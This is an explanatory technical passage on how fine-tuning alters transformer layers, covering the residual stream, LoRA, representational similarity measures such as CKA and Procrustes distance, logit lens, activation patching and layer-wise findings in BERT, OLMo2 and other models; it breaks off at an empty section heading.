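# Where in a transformer's layers fine-tuning acts, and what different languages share in the middle layers

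## Background: how a transformer's layers work and what fine-tuning changes

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer below. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces the base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller dataset or towards a new objective, for example to make a chatbot or coding assistant. Fine-tuning affects different layers differently. Locating its effects can help determine whether it has changed the information stored in the model or only how the model uses that information in its output.

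### From prompt to prediction

A tokenizer splits a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. This example assumes that each word is one token. The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. That row, called the token's embedding, is the starting vector at that position, and the vector stays the same length through every layer. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

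Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head does the same kind of sum. At the position of "is", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token so far. The comparison gives scores, which the head converts into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

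Here $i$ is the current position, $j$ runs over that position and the earlier ones, and $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then takes another vector from each of these positions and outputs their weighted sum. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" therefore copies information about France into the position of "is". Since a position cannot attend to later ones, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model's prediction comes from there.

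The other block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the MLP as a memory with keys and values. Each column of the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the vector. When the pattern is present, the MLP adds the matching row of the second matrix, the value, to its output. For example, a neuron might respond to "capital" together with "France" and add a vector favouring "Paris", though neurons in real models seldom have such clearly separate roles.

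In most designs, the MLP works on the vector after attention has added its output. Some models, such as Pythia and CodeGen, instead use parallel blocks, in which attention and the MLP both start from the same vector and the layer sums their outputs. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) treats the two designs separately.

### The residual stream

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and the name has stuck. If $a_\ell$ is what attention adds in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ what the MLP adds, then

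$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

and, after all $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. The vector $h_\ell$ is the model's representation of the token at layer $\ell$. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. Reading means multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writing means adding a vector back in. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream is the only channel through which components in different layers and positions can affect one another.

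The last step turns $h_L$ into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in the usual form:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Modern models also apply it to the input of each block. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then produces one score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because $h_L$ is a sum, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one share from the embedding and one from every block in every layer. These shares add up exactly only if we hold the divisor used in normalisation fixed, because it depends on the whole vector.

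The additive form might suggest that a change to one layer stays in that layer's term. It does not, because every later term depends on the stream at the point where the layer reads it. Suppose training alters layer $k$ and nothing else. Below $k$ the stream is what it was. After layer $k$ it differs by some vector $\delta_k$. The next layer has its old weights but a new input, so the difference after it is

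$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \left[f_{k+1}(h_k + \delta_k) - f_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

where $f_{k+1}$ stands for everything layer $k+1$ adds. The first term is the original change, carried along. The bracket is an unaltered layer's response to an altered input. The same holds for every layer above, and attention also spreads the difference to later tokens in the text. Along the way the difference can grow or shrink. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase information from the stream by writing its negative.

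In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) separate a layer's own change from changes made in earlier layers. They run the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, give the same incoming stream to the base model's version of that layer. The fine-tuning component is the fine-tuned layer's output minus the base layer's output. In the case above, this component is zero in every layer except $k$, although the stream differs from the base model's from $k$ onward.

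Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth. This is the layer's number divided by the total, and it runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 48 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Roughly the first fifth of the layers count as early, the last fifth as late and the rest as middle, though individual studies use different boundaries. In a 32-layer model, layers 1 to 6 are early and layers 26 to 32 are late.

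### What pretraining leaves in the weights

Pretraining repeatedly adjusts all the model's parameters, or weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. It reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text, then a stage that accustoms the model to long documents.

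A base model's knowledge is held in its weights, not in a list of facts. It knows the capital of France in the sense that, given a suitable context, its weights produce a vector from which it can predict "Paris". A base model also does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with three more, because quizzes on the web look like that. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the base model as having "knowledge without behavior".

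Base training and fine-tuning can overlap in the kind of data they use. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining data, so the base model has already seen the kind of material used to fine-tune it. Comparing the base and fine-tuned weights shows only the changes made during fine-tuning.

### The kinds of fine-tuning

Anyone who fine-tunes a model makes two choices that are largely independent: which parameters may move, and what signal moves them.

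Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in the model, usually including the embedding and unembedding matrices. A simple variant freezes some layers and trains the rest. For example, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) includes among its comparisons a version of GPT-2 in which only the last two layers are trained. Because the engineer chooses which layers to train, the location of the weight changes does not show where the model would have changed if every layer had been trainable.

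LoRA, the method Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins exactly where the base model left off. The method limits the form of the change, and does not by itself favour any depth. But only matrices that receive an addition can move, and Hu and colleagues adapted the attention matrices alone. A study that copies them cannot find weight change in the MLPs, because there is none to find. More recent practice covers all the matrices, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from an AI company that tested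 both options, favours it.

LoRA results are limited as evidence about fine-tuning in general for two reasons. First, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a pattern seen under one may not hold under the other. Second, the trained update may differ from the change that ends up in the released model. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, merged a very small LoRA update into a 120-billion-parameter model and rounded the result to its ordinary 16-bit storage format. Only 34% of the update's size remained. In a release that stores weights more coarsely, 7% remained, and the weights held in 4 bits did not change at all.

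Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed on the answer. Olmo 3's reasoning models were trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Like the two methods described next, supervised fine-tuning can change any parameter the engineer has not frozen.

Preference training uses judgements of which answer is better. In the older form, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) summarises, people rank a model's outputs and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The reward model's parameters are not part of the finished language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)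 trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* stresses that training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Each attempt also provides little information, roughly one bit. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which supplied some 320,000 bits in total, while the smallest possible LoRA on that model has 3 million parameters.

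### Three meanings of "where"

"Where fine-tuning acts" can mean where the weights change, where the activations (the vectors in the residual stream) change on the same inputs, or where the change matters for behaviour. The third sense concerns causal importance, meaning how much the model's behaviour shifts when someone alters, replaces or removes a given layer or component.

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An engineer takes a 32-layer model, freezes everything except layer 8, and trains it to decline questions about drug doses. After training, layer 8 adds a distinctive vector to the residual stream whenever a prompt asks about a dose. An attention head in layer 20, whose weights have not changed, responds to that vector by adding another that makes the word "Sorry" more likely. The layers above also respond to the altered stream. The difference from the base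 model is largest at layer 32, but most of it lies in directions that have little effect on the unembedding matrix's output.

Fine-tuning has changed the weights only in layer 8, but the activations have changed from layer 8 upwards, most of all in the top layers. The refusal depends on layer 8 and also on layer 20, whose weights have not changed. Restoring the old weights in layer 8 or silencing the head in layer 20 makes the model give doses again. Removing what layer 28 adds does not affect the refusal, even though the activations there have changed a lot.

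Some recent studies therefore take these measurements separately on the same models. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how much each layer's weights change, then swaps blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models to see how performance changes. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on the distinction between how much a layer changes and how much it matters causally.

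Where the weights change matters most clearly in unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Suppose a developer trains a 32-layer model until it no longer states a certain fact, and only the weights in layer 32 change. On the same input, $h_{31}$ is then the same vector as in the base model, so it still carries whatever information it had about the fact. Only its conversion into words is different. Someone with access to the weights could put the old last layer back, or apply the output step directly to $h_{31}$, a technique known as the logit lens.

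The reverse inference, that an early weight change removes knowledge, is weaker. In the invented case, the change came early, at relative depth 0.25, but the model still knew the doses, so depth alone does not show whether knowledge is gone. Keeping the knowledge is sometimes the goal. Sandha and colleagues set out to correct how a coding model acts without disturbing its knowledge or reasoning. Unlearning, however, fails if the knowledge remains, and asking in a second language is one way to check. If a model's middle layers represent the same meaning similarly in English and Swahili, a fact that is concealed only by the final English wording may still come out when someone asks in Swahili.

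## How change in a layer is measured

Researchers can find where the weights change just by comparing the parameters of the base and fine-tuned models. They have to run both models on the same inputs to find where the activations change. They have to alter a model and observe what it does to find where the change matters for behaviour.

### Weight change

Subtracting the base weights $W_b$ from the fine-tuned weights $W_s$ gives the weight change $\Delta W$. Its usual size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a whole layer, the changes in its matrices combine as

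$$\Delta\mathcal{W}^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \text{layer } \ell} \lVert W_s - W_b \rVert_F^2}$$

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses this formula but sums over only the four attention matrices, so its measurements leave out any change in the MLPs.

Absolute change tends to be larger in layers with larger weights. Relative change, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert / \lVert W\rVert$, corrects for this, and the two measures can rank layers differently. Suppose layer 5 has a weight norm of 50 and changes by 1, while layer 30 has a weight norm of 200 and changes by 2. Layer 30 has twice the absolute change, but its relative change is 1%, compared with 2% for layer 5.

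Billa uses the relative measure as a control. Layers near the output often receive larger updates, which might by itself explain why their activations change more. In the "equal-step" condition, Billa rescales each layer's update after every training step to 0.001 of that layer's norm, without changing the update's direction. Layers can still move different total distances, because steps in a constant direction add up while steps that keep reversing cancel out.

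Neither version measures how a change affects the model's behaviour. Reordering an MLP's neurons the same way in both of its matrices produces a large $\Delta W$ but leaves the output exactly the same. A much smaller change can alter behaviour if it affects a direction that the residual stream often uses.

### Representational change

Most measures of representational change start from two matrices. The researcher runs the same $n$ texts through the base and fine-tuned models and records the vectors at one layer. Each text gives one row of $X$, from the base model, and one row of $Y$, from the fine-tuned model. The row is usually the average over the text's tokens, which can dilute a change confined to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Billa uses 290 texts and seven relative depths.

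**Cosine similarity** compares each text's two vectors directly and averages the results:

$$S_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The main weakness of this measure is that cosines in language models are high even for unrelated texts, because the vectors tend to share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but without the shared 10 they point in opposite directions. A cosine of 0.95 between base and fine-tuned vectors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between unrelated texts at the same layer. *A Layer-wise Analysis* also reports the mean shift, the distance between the average base vector and the average fine-tuned vector.

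**Linear CKA** compares the relations among the texts. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. The calculation first subtracts each column's mean from $X$ and $Y$. It then forms $XX^\top$, a table of dot products between every pair of texts, and does the same for $Y$. The score measures how well the two tables match:

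$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA runs from 0 to 1, and studies of fine-tuning often report $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ as the amount of change. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling either set of vectors leaves the score the same, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation generally gives the same score whatever the data when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. This applies to Billa's data, which has 290 texts and vectors of at least 768 dimensions.

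**Procrustes distance** looks for the rotation or reflection that best lays one set of vectors over the other, and measures the mismatch that remains. After centring both matrices and scaling each to a Frobenius norm of 1,

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X - YR\rVert_F = \sqrt{2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Some work, including *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), uses the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2.

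Attention patterns need a different measure because each row is a probability distribution over tokens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_j p_j \log(p_j/q_j)$, between the base model's row $p$ and the fine-tuned model's row $q$, then averages over positions, texts and heads. This measures changes in where a head attends, but not in what it copies. If attention moves between two tokens that supply nearly the same vector, the divergence can be large even though the head's output hardly changes.

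### A worked example: rotating four points

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and the base model represents four texts as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Fine-tuning rotates them all by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0).

Every text's new vector is perpendicular to its old one. For the first text, the dot product is $1\times0 + 0\times1 = 0$, and it is also 0 for the other three. Cosine similarity therefore falls from 1 to 0.

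For CKA, both sets already have a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing. The matrix products are

$$X^\top X = Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries of $Y^\top X$ add up to 8. The norms of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both $\sqrt8$, so their product is also 8, and CKA is $8/8 = 1$. Procrustes distance is 0, because turning the points back by 90 degrees makes the two sets coincide. Without that turn, the distance between the normalised sets would be $\sqrt2$.

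Whether the rotation matters depends on the next layer. If that layer uses only the first coordinate, it used to receive 1, 0, −1 and 0 for the four texts and now receives 0, −1, 0 and 1, so its behaviour may be completely different. But if fine-tuning has also rotated the next layer's weights to match, the output stays the same. Cosine similarity exaggerates the change when the weights have rotated to match, while CKA and Procrustes distance miss the change when they haven't.

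High CKA shows that two layers preserve similar geometry, not that one copies the other (*No Free Efficiency*, 2026). *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* describes a CKA of 1 as meaning that fine-tuning has left the representation unchanged, which the example shows is too strong. Reporting cosine similarity alongside CKA helps, since a low cosine with a high CKA points to a rotation or a shift.

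Centring also hides shifts. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the representation of every text, CKA stays at 1 and Procrustes distance at 0, however long the vector is. The mean shift detects such a change, which is realistic because fine-tuning might push every answer towards the same tone or format.

### Weaknesses of CKA

CKA can also change a lot while a network's function stays almost the same. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to keep its outputs while changing the CKA scores between its layers. They raised the similarity between all layers in one version, which had 85.5% accuracy, and lowered it in another, which had 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a sword, with accuracy falling by less than half a percentage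 point. A change in CKA is therefore not enough to show that a network's function has changed. However, the training deliberately targeted CKA, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning distorts the scores this much.

Davari and colleagues traced much of the problem with CKA to shifts in part of the data. In one test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes and moved one cube away from the other. The arrangement within each cube stayed the same and the two groups remained separable, yet CKA fell below 0.2. Moving just one point among tens of thousands far enough can have a similar effect.

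The invented model that declines questions about drug doses would produce this kind of shift, because layer 8 adds a vector only when a prompt contains a question about a dose. The CKA score therefore depends on the choice of test texts as well as on the model. At that layer, it could fall sharply if half the texts contained dose questions, but would stay at 1 if none did.

High CKA scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained network. The early layers had fairly high CKA in both comparisons, although their filters looked very different. Networks that receive the same images will share some structure in their early layers whatever they have learned. Similarly, high CKA between early layers before and after fine-tuning may not mean that those layers stayed the same.

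CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, because it squares the singular values that a Procrustes-type measure adds (*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, 2024). If vectors vary 10 times as much in one direction as in another, and fine-tuning completely scrambles the weaker direction, CKA falls only from 1 to 0.9999, whereas Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.14. If the next layer relies on the weaker direction, CKA misses almost all of the change that matters. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Procrustes distance consistently outperformed linear CKA in the benchmarks of a 2021 comparison.

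Small samples inflate the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when dimensions greatly outnumber inputs. For two random matrices of the same width $D$, the approximation they give reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{D}{D+n+1}$$

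Pure noise would score about 0.73 with Billa's 290 texts and 768 dimensions, and about 0.80 with the 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions in *A Layer-wise Analysis*. Real representations vary along far fewer directions than they have dimensions, so the score expected by chance is probably much lower. Shuffling the rows of one matrix and recalculating the score gives an estimate of it.

Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which uses an unbiased estimate for each part of the formula and can range from −1 to 1. This removes most of the bias, but some can remain because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) states that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

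At the other extreme, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that the linear CKA between two networks computing the same function can tend to zero when one duplicates some features many times. This is less of a concern when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights.

Davari and colleagues advise using several measures. Billa does so and finds that, in all 226 main runs, CKA and Procrustes distance agree on whether change increases or decreases with depth. This agreement makes an error due to CKA's squaring unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a missed rotation or uniform shift, which neither measure detects.

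### Reading a layer through the output step

The logit lens instead replaces $h_L$ with $h_\ell$ in the model's output formula, giving $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$, as if layer $\ell$ were the last.

Logit-lens accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction from layer $\ell$ is correct. *A Layer-wise Analysis* scores predictions of the next token. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* measures accuracy on the task of judging whether a review is positive, and uses text-overlap or similarity scores for question answering and translation.

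The lens reads early layers poorly because their vectors are not yet in output form. $W_U$ responds to particular directions, and information held in other directions contributes little until later layers convert it. In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, accuracy stays below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rises above 60% on one benchmark. Layer 50 must still hold the information that the last 14 layers use, at the final position or an earlier one, because those layers have no other source of information about the prompt. Low accuracy at a layer therefore shows only that the output step cannot read the answer there, and the layer may still hold the answer or the information needed to work it out.

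Full fine-tuning can also change the output step, which complicates comparisons between two models. If each model uses its own output step, accuracy at layer 10 may rise even when $h_{10}$ is the same in both. Applying one model's output step to both sets of representations removes this ambiguity.

### Interventions on layers

**Layer swapping** exchanges blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. It tests whether the changes in a block are necessary for a new behaviour and whether they are sufficient for it, and a block can pass only one of these tests. For example, suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to follow instructions. If restoring the base weights in layers 10 to 15 removes this behaviour, the changes in those layers were necessary. If putting the fine-tuned layers 10 to 15 into the base model produces the behaviour, the changes were sufficient.

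Layers adapt to one another during training, so a swapped block and the layers above it receive inputs that differ from those they were trained on. This mismatch may lower performance even if the block contributed little to the new behaviour.

**Freezing layers**, or equivalently **training only some layers**, tests whether the model can learn the task without changing the frozen ones. Billa began with only the layers nearest the output trainable and unfroze more until the final loss was within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis* divides the model into five segments and adds LoRA to selected ones. It keeps the number of trainable parameters nearly constant, because a segment might otherwise do better just by having more of them.

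These experiments show where a model is able to learn a behaviour, not where ordinary fine-tuning would put it.

Researchers can also freeze smaller parts of a model. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* froze the components that two tasks shared and then fine-tuned on one task, which reduced the damage to the other.

### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and leaves the weights alone. A common version uses two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The measure of behaviour might be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Italy prompt. The researcher runs the Italy prompt again but replaces the layer-15 vector at "Italy" with the one recorded at "France". If the difference rises to 2, the patch has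 restored 6 of the 8 points:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Italy}}}{m_{\text{France}} - m_{\text{Italy}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 75\%$$

Researchers can also patch activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. Replacing the whole residual stream after layer 15, at every position, gives the same result as joining the fine-tuned model's embedding and first 15 layers to the base model's remaining layers. Patching a single head or position is more precise than swapping whole layers.

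The result depends on which two runs are used. The France and Italy prompts name different countries but both ask for a capital, so this patch cannot identify the components that recognise the request. A component may also appear unimportant because another one compensates for it. A patched run combines activations that might never occur together naturally, so some of the damage may come from the combination itself.

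Patching every connection in a large model separately would take a great many runs. **Edge attribution patching**, or EAP, estimates all the effects from a run on the original prompt, a run on a corrupted one, and a gradient calculation. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, $u$, to the input of a later one, $v$. Its score is

$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_{v}\,m(x)\cdot \Delta_{u\to v}(x)\right]\right|$$

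Here $\Delta_{u\to v}$ is how much $u$'s contribution to the input of $v$ differs between the two prompts. The gradient $\nabla_v m$ is the rate at which the behavioural measure $m$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. Multiplying them gives a first-order estimate of the change in $m$, which assumes that the rate stays constant over the whole of $\Delta_{u\to v}$.

That assumption fails where a response levels off. Suppose $m$ rises from 0 to 1 as an activation $a$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at zero, but actual patching would reduce $m$ from 1 to 0. The formula also averages over prompts before taking the absolute value, so an edge that raises $m$ on half of them and lowers it equally on the rest scores zero.

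*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* checked its EAP scores with real patching. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring edges reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. EAP therefore found edges that matter more than average, but much of the damage came from disturbing so many edges at once. The rankings also depended partly on how the prompts were corrupted. Replacing the mask token with another word gave rankings that correlated at 0.71 to 0.72 with the originals.

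EAP on a fine-tuned model alone finds the components that the model's performance depends on, but these may have been just as important in the base model. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, make this point about any method that examines a single version of a model. They also note that CKA can locate a difference between two versions without showing that the difference affects behaviour.

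| Measure or intervention | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weight change | Where the weights change | Tends to be larger where weights are larger |
| Relative weight change | Where the weights change | Does not measure the effect on the output |
| Cosine similarity | Where the activations change | Runs high even for unrelated texts |
| Mean shift | Where the activations change | Misses changes that leave the average in place |
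| Linear CKA | Where the activations change | Misses rotations; sensitive to outliers and partial shifts |
| Procrustes distance | Where the activations change | Misses rotations and uniform shifts |
| Attention divergence | Where the activations change | Leaves out what the head copies |
| Logit-lens accuracy | Where the activations change, as read by the output step | Reads early layers poorly |
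| Layer swapping | Where the change matters for behaviour | Creates mismatches between layers |
| Freezing or training only some layers | Where the change matters for behaviour, when training is restricted | Other layers can compensate during training |
| Activation patching | Where the change matters for behaviour, if the runs come from the two models | Depends on the choice of runs |
| Edge attribution patching | Where behaviour depends on a component, as an estimate | Fails where responses level off |

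## Why the last layers change most

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations most near the output. Researchers first saw this in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and have since found it in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The cause is less clear. Small changes in lower layers may add up on the way to the output. Training may also change the weights more near the output, or the last layers may do the work that has to change most for a new task. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

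### The pattern in BERT

The version of BERT in most of these studies has 12 layers. In pretraining it fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, and researchers usually fine-tune it with a small extra output layer for the new task. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared attention weights before and after fine-tuning on several language tasks. The last two layers changed most on every task except judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

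Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, looked at the representations themselves. They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity between pairs of them at each layer, and correlated the base model's similarities with the fine-tuned model's. Layers near the input hardly changed, but the tasks differed in how far down the change reached:

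- After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still correlated at 0.84 with the base model.
- After training to find answers in a passage, the model matched the base version up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply.
- After training to label the grammatical relations between words, it began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

For the first two tasks, the representations also changed much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences.

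A layer can change a lot and still keep most of its information. When Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information from the fine-tuned models, accuracy mostly fell by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Zhou and Srikumar's *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their original arrangement. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi, 2021) found a larger shift. In BERT and the similar models RoBERTa and XLNet, linguistic information was spread across the layers before fine-tuning and concentrated in the lower ones afterwards, leaving the upper layers for the task. BERT kept this information in higher layers than the other two did.

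### Measurements in newer models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* covers four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. It uses these families because each offers a base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 in the last layer. The mean shift stays below 1.0 for most layers and exceeds 12 at the end. Some of that increase may occur because the representation vectors in both versions get much longer over roughly the last fifth of the layers. Longer vectors alone cannot explain the fall in CKA, because CKA ignores overall scale.

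Weight changes also rise in the later layers. In OLMo2-13B, the change is about 0.05 in the early layers, climbs from the midpoint and passes 0.10 in the last layer. These figures come from a separate fine-tuning run, not from the released models used for the CKA scores. They are absolute changes, so without the size of each layer's weights, we cannot tell whether the relative change also doubled. They also cover only the attention matrices. *GradES* (2025) found that the MLP matrices of a small Qwen model had larger gradients than its attention matrices throughout fine-tuning, so the MLPs may well have changed too.

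The drop in CKA can be larger than in OLMo2. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports scores between 0.7 and 0.9 over roughly the last tenth of the layers, across four models and all its tasks. The drop can also be nearly absent. In *SliceFine* (2025), CKA stayed high even in the final layer after training on two paraphrase tasks, but fell in the upper layers after training to judge sentiment or grammaticality. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case outside language. The researchers fine-tuned a transformer, originally trained on planetary orbits, to predict forces from a small, narrow dataset. CKA stayed near 1.0 in the early layers and fell below 0.2 in the deep ones, where the weights had changed by about 10%.

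Billa ran the broadest comparison. The main experiments cover nine models with 110 to 350 million parameters, two of which (Mamba and RWKV) are not transformers. Each model was trained further on four or five objectives under five ordinary training set-ups, for a total of 190 runs. In 189 of them, a straight line fitted to the change at seven depths slopes upwards towards the output. The slope is also positive in six larger models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For the OPT family, trained on next-token prediction, it stays between 0.18 and 0.22 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

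The figure of 189 out of 190 includes 38 runs in which Billa froze the bottom half of the layers, which favours an upward slope. An upward slope also does not mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160M on sentence similarity, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at a relative depth of 0.10, about 1.2 from 0.40 to 0.75, and 0.57 at the output. The fitted line still rises steeply because the first point is so low.

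How much of the change falls in the final layer depends heavily on the model. Billa adds up $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ over the seven sampled depths and gives the final layer's share:

| Model | Final layer's share of the sampled change |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 37% |
| BERT-base | 41% |
| Pythia-160M | 47% |
| CodeGen-350M | 56% |
| BERT-large | 57% |
| RWKV | 57% |
| Mamba | 69% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98% |
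| OPT-125M | nearly 100% |

CKA exaggerates these contrasts. When a change is small, $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ grows roughly with its square, while Procrustes distance grows in proportion to it, so modest changes in the middle layers look close to zero by CKA. For OPT-125M trained on next-token prediction, the final layer's share of the change is 100% by CKA, to the precision Billa reports, but 56% by Procrustes distance. For GPT-2, it is about 99% by CKA and 62% by Procrustes distance. The last layer still changes most in both models, but the layers below it change too.

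### Small changes add up

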